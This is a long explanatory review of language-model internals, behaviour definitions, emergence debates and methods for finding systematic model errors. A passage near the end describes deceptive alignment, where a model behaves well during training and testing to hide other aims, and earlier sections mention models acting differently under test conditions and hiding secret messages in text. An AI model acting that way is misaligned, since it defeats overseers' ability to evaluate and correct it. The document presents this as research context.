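# What large language models miss, what they believe and how they store new facts

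## What is inside a language model, and why does that not tell us what it does?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are usually whole words or parts of words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process, producing an essay or a page of code one token at a time. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which a model might receive as six tokens, with the long word split into three ("prepo", "ster", "ous"). A model's vocabulary generally has between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens.

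The probabilities a model computes depend on its weights, the numbers set by training, which many papers call parameters. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and computes probabilities for the next token. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats over a very large body of text. According to Chang and Bergen, models in 2023 had between 100 million and 500 billion weights and trained on 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, in 100,000 to a million steps. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers compare them to see when an ability or a fact appeared.

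After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good responses. Many also use reinforcement learning, where the reward is a prediction of which response people would prefer. Both methods change the network's weights but not its structure.

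### One sentence, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study because it is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers and roughly 120 million weights. Suppose its input is "The capital of France is", which is five tokens.

A table first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, its embedding, and a second list marks the token's place in the sentence. Each layer then computes further lists of 768 numbers and adds them to what is already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and every token position has its own. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and without a rescaling step that they also leave out, the sum after layer ℓ is

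$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum once the attention part of the layer has added its share. All these temporary numbers are activations. They exist only while the model processes this particular input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, and each head uses its weights to compute three shorter lists at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head takes the query at "is" and the key of every token up to that point, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. After division by a constant this gives one score per token, $s_j$. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

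$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

If the scores for "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is" were 0, 1, 0, 4 and 1 (invented numbers), "France" would get a share of about 0.88 and the other four would divide the rest. The head mixes the values in these proportions and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". The model predicts the next token from that position, which now holds information about France.

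The other part of each layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, also known as the feed-forward layer. It works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The weights $W_1$ turn the list into a much longer one. The function σ (in the original design) then sets negative entries to zero, and $W_2$ brings the list back to its old length. Without σ, the whole block would be equivalent to a single multiplication. As a rule of thumb, Barez and colleagues describe attention as routing information and MLPs as transforming it, often by retrieving facts.

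After the last layer, the model uses a final table of weights to score every token in its vocabulary based on the sum at "is", and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Ideally, "Paris" gets a high probability. Newer models change some of the parts, for instance by splitting the MLP into many "experts" and running only a few at a time, but the overall structure is the same.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tracked how the answer forms by applying the final step to the running sum after each layer, as though that layer were the last. They used 225 prompts, covering 15 countries in 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, the name of the country becomes noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. They then replaced the output of single heads with the average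 output for other countries. Replacing either of two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, weakened the right answer most. Both heads attend mainly to the country and carry its name to the last position. According to the paper, a late MLP then adds a component there that shifts the sum from "France" towards "Paris".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the same kind of sentence through GPT-2 Medium, which has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small, and gave a somewhat different account. MLPs in the early and middle layers build up the activations at "France", and heads from layer 14 upwards attend from "is" to "France" and directly raise the score of the capital. The two accounts overlap, since the layer-9 head in GPT-2 small can also turn some country names into capitals by itself. But they differ on where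 the decisive step happens, even though the sentence is about as easy as one could choose.

### Weights and context

To answer a question, a model can draw on its weights, which hold what it learned in training, and on its context, which is the text it is given when it is used, such as the question, the conversation so far or a pasted document. If a user writes "Q: What is the capital of France? A: Paris" before a question about Poland, the model will tend to answer in the same form. Chang and Bergen call this few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the weights. When the conversation ends, its activations are gone, and so is anything the user mentioned, unless the software saves the text and puts it into a later context.

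Language models seem to use partly different machinery to recall facts from pretraining and to retrieve them from the prompt. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports the effect of removing MLPs from the middle and upper layers of several models. These MLPs were crucial when the answer had to come from pretraining, as with capitals, but the models did nearly as well without them when the answer was in the prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, the experimenters also took the update that one MLP had added while turning "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it while the model was processing a nonsense string whose repeating pattern called for "China" as the next word. "Beijing" became the most probable next token. Across all the countries they tried, this intervention made the right capital the most probable token in only 21.3 percent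 of cases.

A correct quotation may come from the model's weights or from a document in its context, and someone who sees only the output cannot tell which.

### Exact arithmetic, unplanned abilities

None of the steps above is secret or complicated. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, trains and runs a small model of this kind in 200 lines of Python, and he describes everything beyond those lines as a matter of efficiency. Nothing in the 200 lines concerns naming capital cities or summarising letters. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Given the weights and enough time, a person could compute the exact probability of "Paris" by hand and still have no idea whether the model would name Portugal's capital correctly or could summarise a letter.

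People find out what a model has learned only after training it. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) uses copying as an example. Nobody built transformers to copy, but in 2019 researchers noticed that these models could reproduce unfamiliar names from earlier in their input. Two years later others found attention heads that do the copying, which led to the discovery of heads that continue more abstract patterns. Researchers had fully understood the basic units all along, because people had made them, but they had to observe the model's output to learn what was worth looking for inside it.

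*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, can plan its rhymes ahead, although the researchers had set out to show that it doesn't. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, its activations already contained candidates for the line's last word, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports such planned words in about half of the poems the researchers examined.

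Addition shows even more clearly that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A behaviour is, roughly, a pattern in the outputs that we can predict from the inputs, and a mechanism is the set of internal steps that produces it. According to Anthropic, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The model could have reached the same answer from a memorised table of sums, or by carrying the one as children learn to. When asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one, so neither its answer nor its explanation reveals the procedure it used.

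The tools for looking inside a language model are limited. In early 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and found that it used activations that represent Texas. When they replaced these with activations that represent California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still observe that most methods of this type explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to trace.

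### Three causes of one wrong answer

Because there is no general way to predict from the weights what a model will do, researchers ask narrower questions. One is which errors models make systematically, especially what they overlook. In his April 2026 talk *Seeing Like a Language Model*, Holtzman asked which aspects of reality are legible to a language model and which it misses. Another question is whether models have beliefs, meaning internal states that represent something as true and guide their answers. The last is how a new fact gets into the weights and is stored there.

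These subjects are connected because a wrong answer can have quite different causes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". Training may never have stored the right fact in the weights. The fact may be stored, but this wording fails to retrieve it. Or the model may retrieve "Paris", but a later step in the computation suppresses it before the model answers. More training data would help if the fact is missing from the weights, but might do little otherwise. And if a slightly different question brought out "Paris", it would be odd to say the model believes the capital is Lyon.

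In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts that models lack from facts they have stored but fail to retrieve. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. To check whether it could retrieve the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). The smallest model, with a billion weights, lacked 85 percent of the facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent, but they failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of all the facts without "thinking", the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer. With thinking, they failed to retrieve 11 or 12 percent.

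That gap comes partly from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. But even when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, GPT-5 without thinking recalled only 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored.

It may be too simple to say that a model "stores" a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that the same fact depends on different weights in different tasks. A model could then have a fact available for completing a sentence but not for another use, and we would have to specify the task when asking whether the model contains the fact.

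The evidence that models retrieve facts without stating them is weaker. Lv and colleagues found that, in every model they studied, the final layer lowers the probability of the correct answer and shifts the output towards common tokens, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. This need not change which answer is most probable, but it shows that an answer can be present in the running sum and become less probable before the end. Anthropic describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could hide an answer altogether. The circuit is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information, unless activations that mark a name as familiar switch it off. When the team forced it off for an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the model made up the claim that he plays chess. If the circuit instead stayed on when the weights contained the answer, the result would look to a user exactly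 like ignorance. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the activations, for example with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property such as truth from them.

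## How can a model's behaviour be defined?

If a behaviour is a pattern in the outputs that we can predict from the inputs, we still have to decide which patterns deserve a name and how good the prediction has to be. Holtzman and colleagues proposed an answer in a 2023 preprint, and the *Journal of Social Computing* published a revised version in 2025. Their argument begins with a hypothetical model.

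### The Newformer

Suppose an industry lab releases a new kind of language model called the Newformer. It has no attention, and gradient descent cannot adjust some of its parts. It beats every transformer on nearly all benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and independent labs confirm the results. The training data are public, but nobody can afford to train the model again, including the lab that made it, and smaller versions don't behave in the same way. How should researchers study it?

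Tools for examining attention heads would be useless if models without attention heads replaced transformers. Something similar happened when transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and kept a running memory. Researchers had learned to visualise the gates that controlled this memory, but transformers have no such gates. According to Holtzman and colleagues, the field moved on before anyone had a theory of how recurrent networks worked.

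Questions about outputs would still apply after the change. Does the Newformer repeat phrases more often than its training text does, as transformers do? How many worked examples does it need in its prompt? Does it tend to copy the input word for word when a user wants a paraphrase? In 2017 Belinkov and Bisk showed that spelling mistakes make machine translation systems perform worse, and anyone could run the same test on the Newformer the day it was released.

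### What a benchmark score leaves out

Benchmarks would work on the Newformer too, since scoring requires only its answers. Holtzman and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the best way for labs to compare models, but consider them a poor way to find out what a model does. They compare a benchmark score to performance data about a bicycle, which nobody could use to work out its gears.

One problem is that people have to think of an ability before they can write a test for it. GPT-2 would summarise an article if the user typed "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after it. A benchmark probably wouldn't have revealed this. People noticed it by reading what the model wrote, and only then measured how well it worked.

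Models can also reach the same score in different ways. In the SNLI dataset, a model has to judge how the second of two sentences relates to the first, for instance whether it follows from it. Researchers found that systems could do well after seeing only the second sentence, so a good score didn't prove that a model had compared the two. In image captioning, standard metrics sometimes gave higher scores to captions that mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, because those captions were worded more like the reference captions.

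Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the same criticism of tests of AI agents, systems that carry out sequences of actions, in *Position*. In their example from robotics, one team restricted a controller to two settings, fully on and fully off. The controller matched conventional ones on standard benchmarks, although such abrupt switching can damage a real machine.

Identifying behaviours can help researchers design better tests. Suppose a new model can hide secret messages in its text. Researchers could build a benchmark for hidden messages, but Holtzman and colleagues would rather combine the behaviour with existing tasks, because the important question is whether the model can do both at once. In their example, GPT-4 hid the word "pooch" in a limerick and in a program for computing Fibonacci numbers, though only with a lot of human selection.

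### Models as complex systems

They conclude that research on language models should look more like biology or the study of weather. In a complex system, many parts interact, and the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from the parts. Chemists know how electric charge is distributed in a water molecule, but that doesn't make waves easy to predict. Copying in transformers was just as hard to predict from the neurons.

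Holtzman and colleagues think language models are the easiest complex systems to study. Researchers can save every activation, repeat an experiment exactly, and change some weights while keeping the original model intact. They also say there are no observer effects, because a model treats the same input alike no matter who sends it or why. This is true of identical inputs, but test prompts often differ from ordinary ones, and a model can respond to the difference. Holtzman and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that experimenters may leak their expectations into the test data. Most of these advantages also depend on access to the weights. A company that offers its model only through an online service can change it without telling anyone.

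### A rule that saves bits

The formal definition starts from a model M, which takes an input from the set X of possible inputs, such as all strings of up to 2,048 tokens. It also takes some randomness from a source R, because the program usually picks among the likely tokens by chance. It returns an output from the set Y:

$$M: X \times R \to Y$$

A behaviour is a simpler function, B. It takes the same inputs but returns only a feature, from a set of features F:

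$$B: X \to F$$

For example, B might predict whether a given prompt will send the model into a repetition loop, where it writes the same words over and over. In effect, B is a small model of a larger model, and the paper calls it a metamodel.

How much does B explain? Holtzman and colleagues measure this with entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. B explains M to the extent that knowing B's prediction reduces our uncertainty about M's output, a quantity called mutual information:

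$$I(M;B) = H(M) - H(M \mid B)$$

Take an invented example. A researcher tries 1,000 prompts, of which 250 contain a repeated phrase. Of those 250, 150 end in a loop, against 50 of the other 750. Without any rule, the chance of a loop is 200 in 1,000, and the uncertainty about looping is

$$-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

Now let B sort the prompts by whether they contain a repeated phrase. If they do, the chance of a loop is 60 percent, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty, more than before. If they don't, the chance is under 7 percent, which leaves 0.353 bits. The average, weighted by the size of the groups, is

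$$0.25 \times 0.971 + 0.75 \times 0.353 \approx 0.51 \text{ bits}$$

So the rule removes 0.21 bits, or about 30 percent, of the uncertainty about looping. But looping is only one feature of an answer, and the rule removes very little of the much greater uncertainty about the full text.

A good behaviour should also be simple. If |C(B)| is the number of bits it takes to write B down, the best behaviour is the one that minimises

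$$|C(B)| + \alpha\, H(M \mid B)$$

The number α sets the weight of prediction relative to brevity, and it should be larger when there are many outputs to explain. If the rule about repeated phrases took 200 bits to write down and saved 0.21 bits per answer, it would save more bits than it used after about 950 answers.

Without the first term, the winning B could be absurd. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token, with no randomness. Then B can be a copy of M, which predicts every output perfectly but teaches us nothing. The length term penalises this copy heavily, since a model with 175 billion weights takes up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. But the copy still wins if α is large enough, because it removes the uncertainty that a short rule leaves about each output. The formula can't replace judgement about what counts as an explanation. Holtzman and colleagues also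 want behaviours to suggest new hypotheses about the model, which they don't try to express in bits.

### Four relations between training text and output

Another way to explain a behaviour is to look for its origin in the training data. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish four cases.

A shared behaviour occurs in both a model's training data and its output. For example, people on the internet write summaries after "TL;DR", and GPT-2 did too. Shared behaviours are the easiest to find, because a researcher who sees a pattern in one place can search for it in the other.

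An idiosyncratic behaviour doesn't seem to come directly from the training data. For example, many large translation models sometimes produce an empty translation.

In a contingent behaviour, a pattern in the training data produces a different pattern in the output. The paper gives an uncertain example, the "hidden vocabulary" of the image generator DALL·E 2. In 2022 two researchers reported that certain nonsense words consistently made the model produce certain kinds of picture. Others disputed this, but the claim is hard to refute, because even if an experiment showed that one nonsense word lacked its supposed meaning, the model could still have a hidden vocabulary with other meanings.

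Finally, an unexpressed behaviour is one that appears in the training data but not in the model's output. For example, human authors keep the facts of a long story consistent, but the models of 2023 failed to do this in very long documents. If a newer model managed it, the behaviour would become a shared one.

The classification is only as reliable as our knowledge of the training data. A behaviour may look idiosyncratic until someone finds its source in the training data, and outsiders can hardly check if a company keeps that data secret.

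### Whose inputs and whose categories?

How much a rule explains depends on the inputs. Suppose only 10 prompts in 1,000 contain a repeated phrase, while the chance of a loop within each group stays the same. The rule about repetition then explains about 0.014 bits instead of 0.21. Holtzman and colleagues also consider giving every possible input equal weight, which they call the mechanistic distribution. Almost all possible strings are gibberish, so a behaviour would then have to predict what the model does with gibberish. They see this as closer to the aim of fully reverse-engineering a model, but it has little to do with how people use one.

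Anyone who says that a behaviour explains a model should specify the inputs for which this is true. This matters most when a model acts differently under test conditions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests can fail to distinguish such a model from one that behaves well everywhere, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

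People also choose the set of features, F. They can only predict features they have thought of, and these may not be the ones that best describe a model. Holtzman and colleagues reply that models learn to imitate human text and images, so they will always show some patterns that people can recognise. That seems right for copying and repetition, but it doesn't follow that such patterns explain the most. A later paper by Holtzman and Chenhao Tan gives the example of a comma in a prompt, which a reader might consider meaningless although the model has learned that well-placed commas tend to precede correct answers to maths problems. The paper also raises the possibility that models use concepts no human has.

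### Prompting as an experiment

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends the most obvious way to study behaviour, which is to write prompts and see what comes back. Holtzman and Tan think many researchers dismiss this method because they confuse prompt science with prompt engineering. Prompt engineers look for the wording that gets the best result on a task and need not care why it works, whereas prompt scientists vary the wording to test a falsifiable claim, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on maths problems. In 2022 researchers found that it did, and developers later trained models to reason this way without the prompt.

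A 2024 study of simple ciphers shows how much one can learn about a model without examining its internals. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that a model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. The model also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. Newer models may well handle every shift, but this pattern is still a behaviour in the formal sense, because a short rule about the shift predicts whether the answer will be right. The pattern also points to a cause in the training text.

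However, a tiny change in a prompt's wording can produce a very different answer. Holtzman and Tan accept that this is a nuisance for users but regard it as useful to scientists, because it shows which details of the input affect the output. This is a fair reply as long as researchers vary the wording, since a result from a single prompt may be true only of that prompt.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start instead from the mechanism, trying to work out the computations inside a network. Holtzman and Tan consider the two approaches complementary, but believe that behaviour usually has to come first. For instance, studying copying led researchers to induction heads, which continue patterns. In contrast, several teams found anisotropy, the tendency of a model's embeddings to point in similar directions, without knowing which behaviour it served. Holtzman and colleagues describe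 how these teams took it for a defect and tried to correct it, before later work suggested that it may do no harm and might even help.

Holtzman and Tan overstate their case when they write that interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme planning surprised the Anthropic researchers who found it, and asking the model how it adds would not have shown them its method.

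Barez and colleagues raise a more serious objection, about safety. Developers train models on human feedback and try to provoke them into bad behaviour, but both methods judge a model by its outputs, so they can fail if the model behaves well during training and testing to hide other aims. This is known as deceptive alignment. A rule that fits all the observed behaviour would then be wrong about the behaviour that matters most. Looking inside the model might reveal the difference, but according to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, it is an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behaviour and not to a superficial habit.

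In practice the two camps have moved closer together. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on reverse-engineering whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, and developing new ones only if those fail.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Much of the literature uses "emergent" in a narrower sense than Holtzman does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Adding three-digit numbers is an example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports accuracy of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with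 175 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributed emergent abilities to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the full answer is right with probability $p^5$. Improving p from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3 percent to 33 and then 77 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Scoring only full answers makes the ability seem to appear from almost nothing, even though the model was already getting half the tokens right.

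They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original measure. They also looked at abilities others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. Over 92 percent of these appeared under two of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

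A jump in a score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the model. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with a threshold can jump even when the underlying quantity rises only in small steps. Schaeffer drew a broader conclusion in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying he saw no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments don't establish this, because they concern how scores change with model size, and a behaviour can improve smoothly with size yet be impossible to predict from the neurons.

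They also do not show that all jumps come from the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were sets of exam questions and maths word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the team also measured the probability of the right choice, which has no threshold, and found the same turning point. The Brier score, another continuous measure, gave a less clear result because it began to improve earlier. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to the team's training text and the way they split it into tokens.

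Some sudden successes may have a simpler explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports Lu and colleagues' view that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. On this view, larger models mostly get better at using the prompt.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that part of the dispute comes from training only one model of each size. They trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. The share that succeeded grew gradually with model size,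 but a researcher who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump at the first size where the model happened to succeed. The two groups remained when the team switched to a continuous measure of error, so the metric had not created them.

The same happened with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a real language model with half a billion weights. The team reset its last attention layer and output table in 80 random ways, then trained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When a tenth of the text was exam questions, some versions scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The sudden gain therefore came largely from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

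Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the network for the cause of sudden changes in ability. They used checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models with published training histories. The models had from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The ability appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. The team then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This alone restored most of the missing performance. The models are small and the tasks simple, but the experiment traces a sudden change in output to a particular change in the network, which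 a score cannot do.

Krakauer and colleagues, who come from complexity science, think most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In their sense, emergence requires a new and much shorter description of a system that still predicts it well enough, as when engineers describe a fluid by its pressure and density and ignore the individual molecules. The change doesn't have to be sudden. In a language model, they would also want to see that the network has formed such a compressed representation and uses it to succeed at the task. Holtzman and colleagues also ask for short rules, but these only have to predict outputs. The rule about repeated phrases could pass their test whether or not anything in the network represents repetition.

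## How do researchers find errors that a model makes systematically?

An error is systematic if a model makes it more often on a class of inputs that someone can describe, and this holds for new examples of that class. Researchers can then use the description to predict where the model is more likely to fail, whereas a list of individual mistakes helps little with this.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide whether such a rule is worth knowing. If W is the set of questions a model gets wrong, C the set it gets right and G a group of questions with something in common, then

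$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|} \qquad \text{error ratio}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap C|}$$

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Forty of the questions involve dates, and it gets 16 of these wrong and 24 right. This group has a coverage of 16 percent (16 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (16 wrong answers divided by 24 right ones). A useful pattern needs both numbers to be fairly high. A group called "difficult problems" would cover most of the errors, but also many questions that the model answers correctly. A group of three questions about Portuguese kings might have a very high error ratio but include almost none of the errors.

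Stringham and colleagues used a threshold error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. They applied it to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards, leaving out one standard on which accuracy was zero. For GPT-4o, one standard reached the threshold and accounted for 11.2 percent of the errors. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, five standards reached it and accounted for 37.6 percent. Most of each model's errors were therefore outside these standards.

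### Patterns that arise by chance

Now imagine that a model gets 10 percent of all questions wrong and that these mistakes are pure scatter. A group of 40 questions will contain four errors on average. The chance of ten or more is

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{40-k} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5 percent. A researcher who examined one group and found ten errors would have good reason to be suspicious. But a program can easily sort the same questions into 500 groups, by topic, length, wording and so on. Two or three of those groups will then reach ten errors by chance, since 500 × 0.005 is 2.5. Each will show an error rate of 25 percent or more, and someone will probably think of a plausible explanation for it.

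A stricter threshold reduces the number of false patterns. If a group needs 13 errors to count, the expected number among the 500 groups falls to about 0.04. But the researcher would then miss about 58 percent of groups with a true error rate of 30 percent, three times the average. Setting the threshold also requires knowing how many groups there were. When a language model reads a set of failures and suggests what they have in common, nobody knows how many other descriptions would have seemed just as good.

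A better remedy is to test the model again on new questions. For each suspicious group, the researcher collects 40 new questions that fit its description. A false pattern has only a 0.5 percent chance of reaching ten errors a second time, while a group with a true error rate of 30 percent has about an 80 percent chance. The new questions must be a fair sample of all those that fit the description, including ones the model gets right. The description must also be precise enough for another person to find or write more questions that fit it.

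### Testing a suspicion

In the traditional method, a researcher who suspects that a model struggles with a certain feature writes some questions with that feature and others that are as similar as possible without it, then compares the error rates. Each comparison tests one hypothesis. Because the hypothesis comes before the data, researchers are less likely to mistake a chance pattern for a real weakness. The cipher study that compared common shifts with rare ones used this method. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, was an early framework for testing the behaviour of language software. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) counts it among the methods that rely on people to prepare the tests.

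A similar comparison can show whether a feature causes errors or only accompanies them. Suppose a model often fails on long word problems. The cause may be the length itself or the extra conditions that long problems may contain. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) proposes adding a suspected cause to problems the model has solved and removing it from problems the model got wrong. If the change alters the right answer, researchers have to work out the new one.

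Several causes can act together, so Yang divides the effect between them using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy is 90 percent on plain problems, 70 percent on long ones, 80 percent on ones with an extra condition and 40 percent on those with both. Making a problem longer lowers accuracy by 20 points if done first and 40 if done second, an average of 30. Adding the condition lowers it by 10 or 30 points, an average of 20. Together, the averages account for the full loss of 50 points. The calculation is accurate only to the extent that each edit changes just the intended feature. If a language model makes a problem longer and also vaguer, the calculation will attribute both effects to length.

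### Asking a model what the failures have in common

Researchers can find weaknesses that nobody suspected by starting from the failures. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes D5, a system that takes two collections of text and a statement of what the user wants to learn. A language model reads samples from both collections and proposes differences between them. A language model then checks each proposal against the texts, and D5 returns those that the texts support. If one collection contains the questions a model got wrong and the other contains the questions it got right, D5 returns a list of possible failure patterns.

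Stringham and colleagues tested whether D5 and three other methods could recover known patterns. These were the MathCAMPS standards above their threshold, plus school and university subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For the simplest method, they gave GPT-4o all the failed questions and asked what the questions had in common. The other two methods grouped questions by their embeddings, then had a model describe each group. Another model, o3-mini, rated how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. The researchers found that descriptions rated 4 were generally detailed enough to teach to people, while those rated 3 often left out something important.

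The simplest method did best overall. It scored between 2.86 and 4.47 across seven combinations of model and dataset, and beat D5 in six of them without using any correct answers. D5 scored between 2.40 and 3.43. IntegrAI, an embedding method from an earlier study, never exceeded 3.25. When the researchers also supplied the failing model's written reasoning, the results were mixed. Some descriptions became vaguer and referred to the number of steps in a problem instead of the mathematical concept.

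But this test measures only how many known patterns a method finds. Adding ten false patterns does not lower the score, and a method that uses only failed questions is likely to add false ones. For example, if half of the failed questions mention money, that means little when half of the correctly answered ones do too. The score of 4.47 also came from the maths part of MMLU, where every subject exceeded the threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so almost any subject the method named would have counted as correct.

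### Searching with new questions

A fixed set of questions may contain only one or two examples of a weakness. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates more questions, starting from those in benchmarks. To test a model, the program has another language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, write a new question and establish a reference answer using web search or Python code. The model under test then replies, and GPT-5.2 compares the reply with the reference answer.

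The program then chooses which question to build on. It can move to a topic it has hardly explored, or make small changes to a question to see whether the failure recurs. Huang and colleagues treat this as a tree search, in which each new question v branches off from an earlier one, u. The program picks the branch with the highest score:

$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of questions built on v that the model failed, and N is the number of times the program has built on a question. The constant β controls how strongly the program favours branches it has rarely tried. If N(u) is 20 and β is 0.5, a branch with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87. A branch with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the program tries that one next.

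Finally, GPT-5.2 describes how each answer went wrong, and the program clusters the failures by both question and error, so that it doesn't merely sort them by topic. A language model then describes each cluster. It receives typical failures from the cluster's centre, along with failures from the edge that are paired with similar questions the tested model got right. These pairs are meant to stop the description from becoming too broad.

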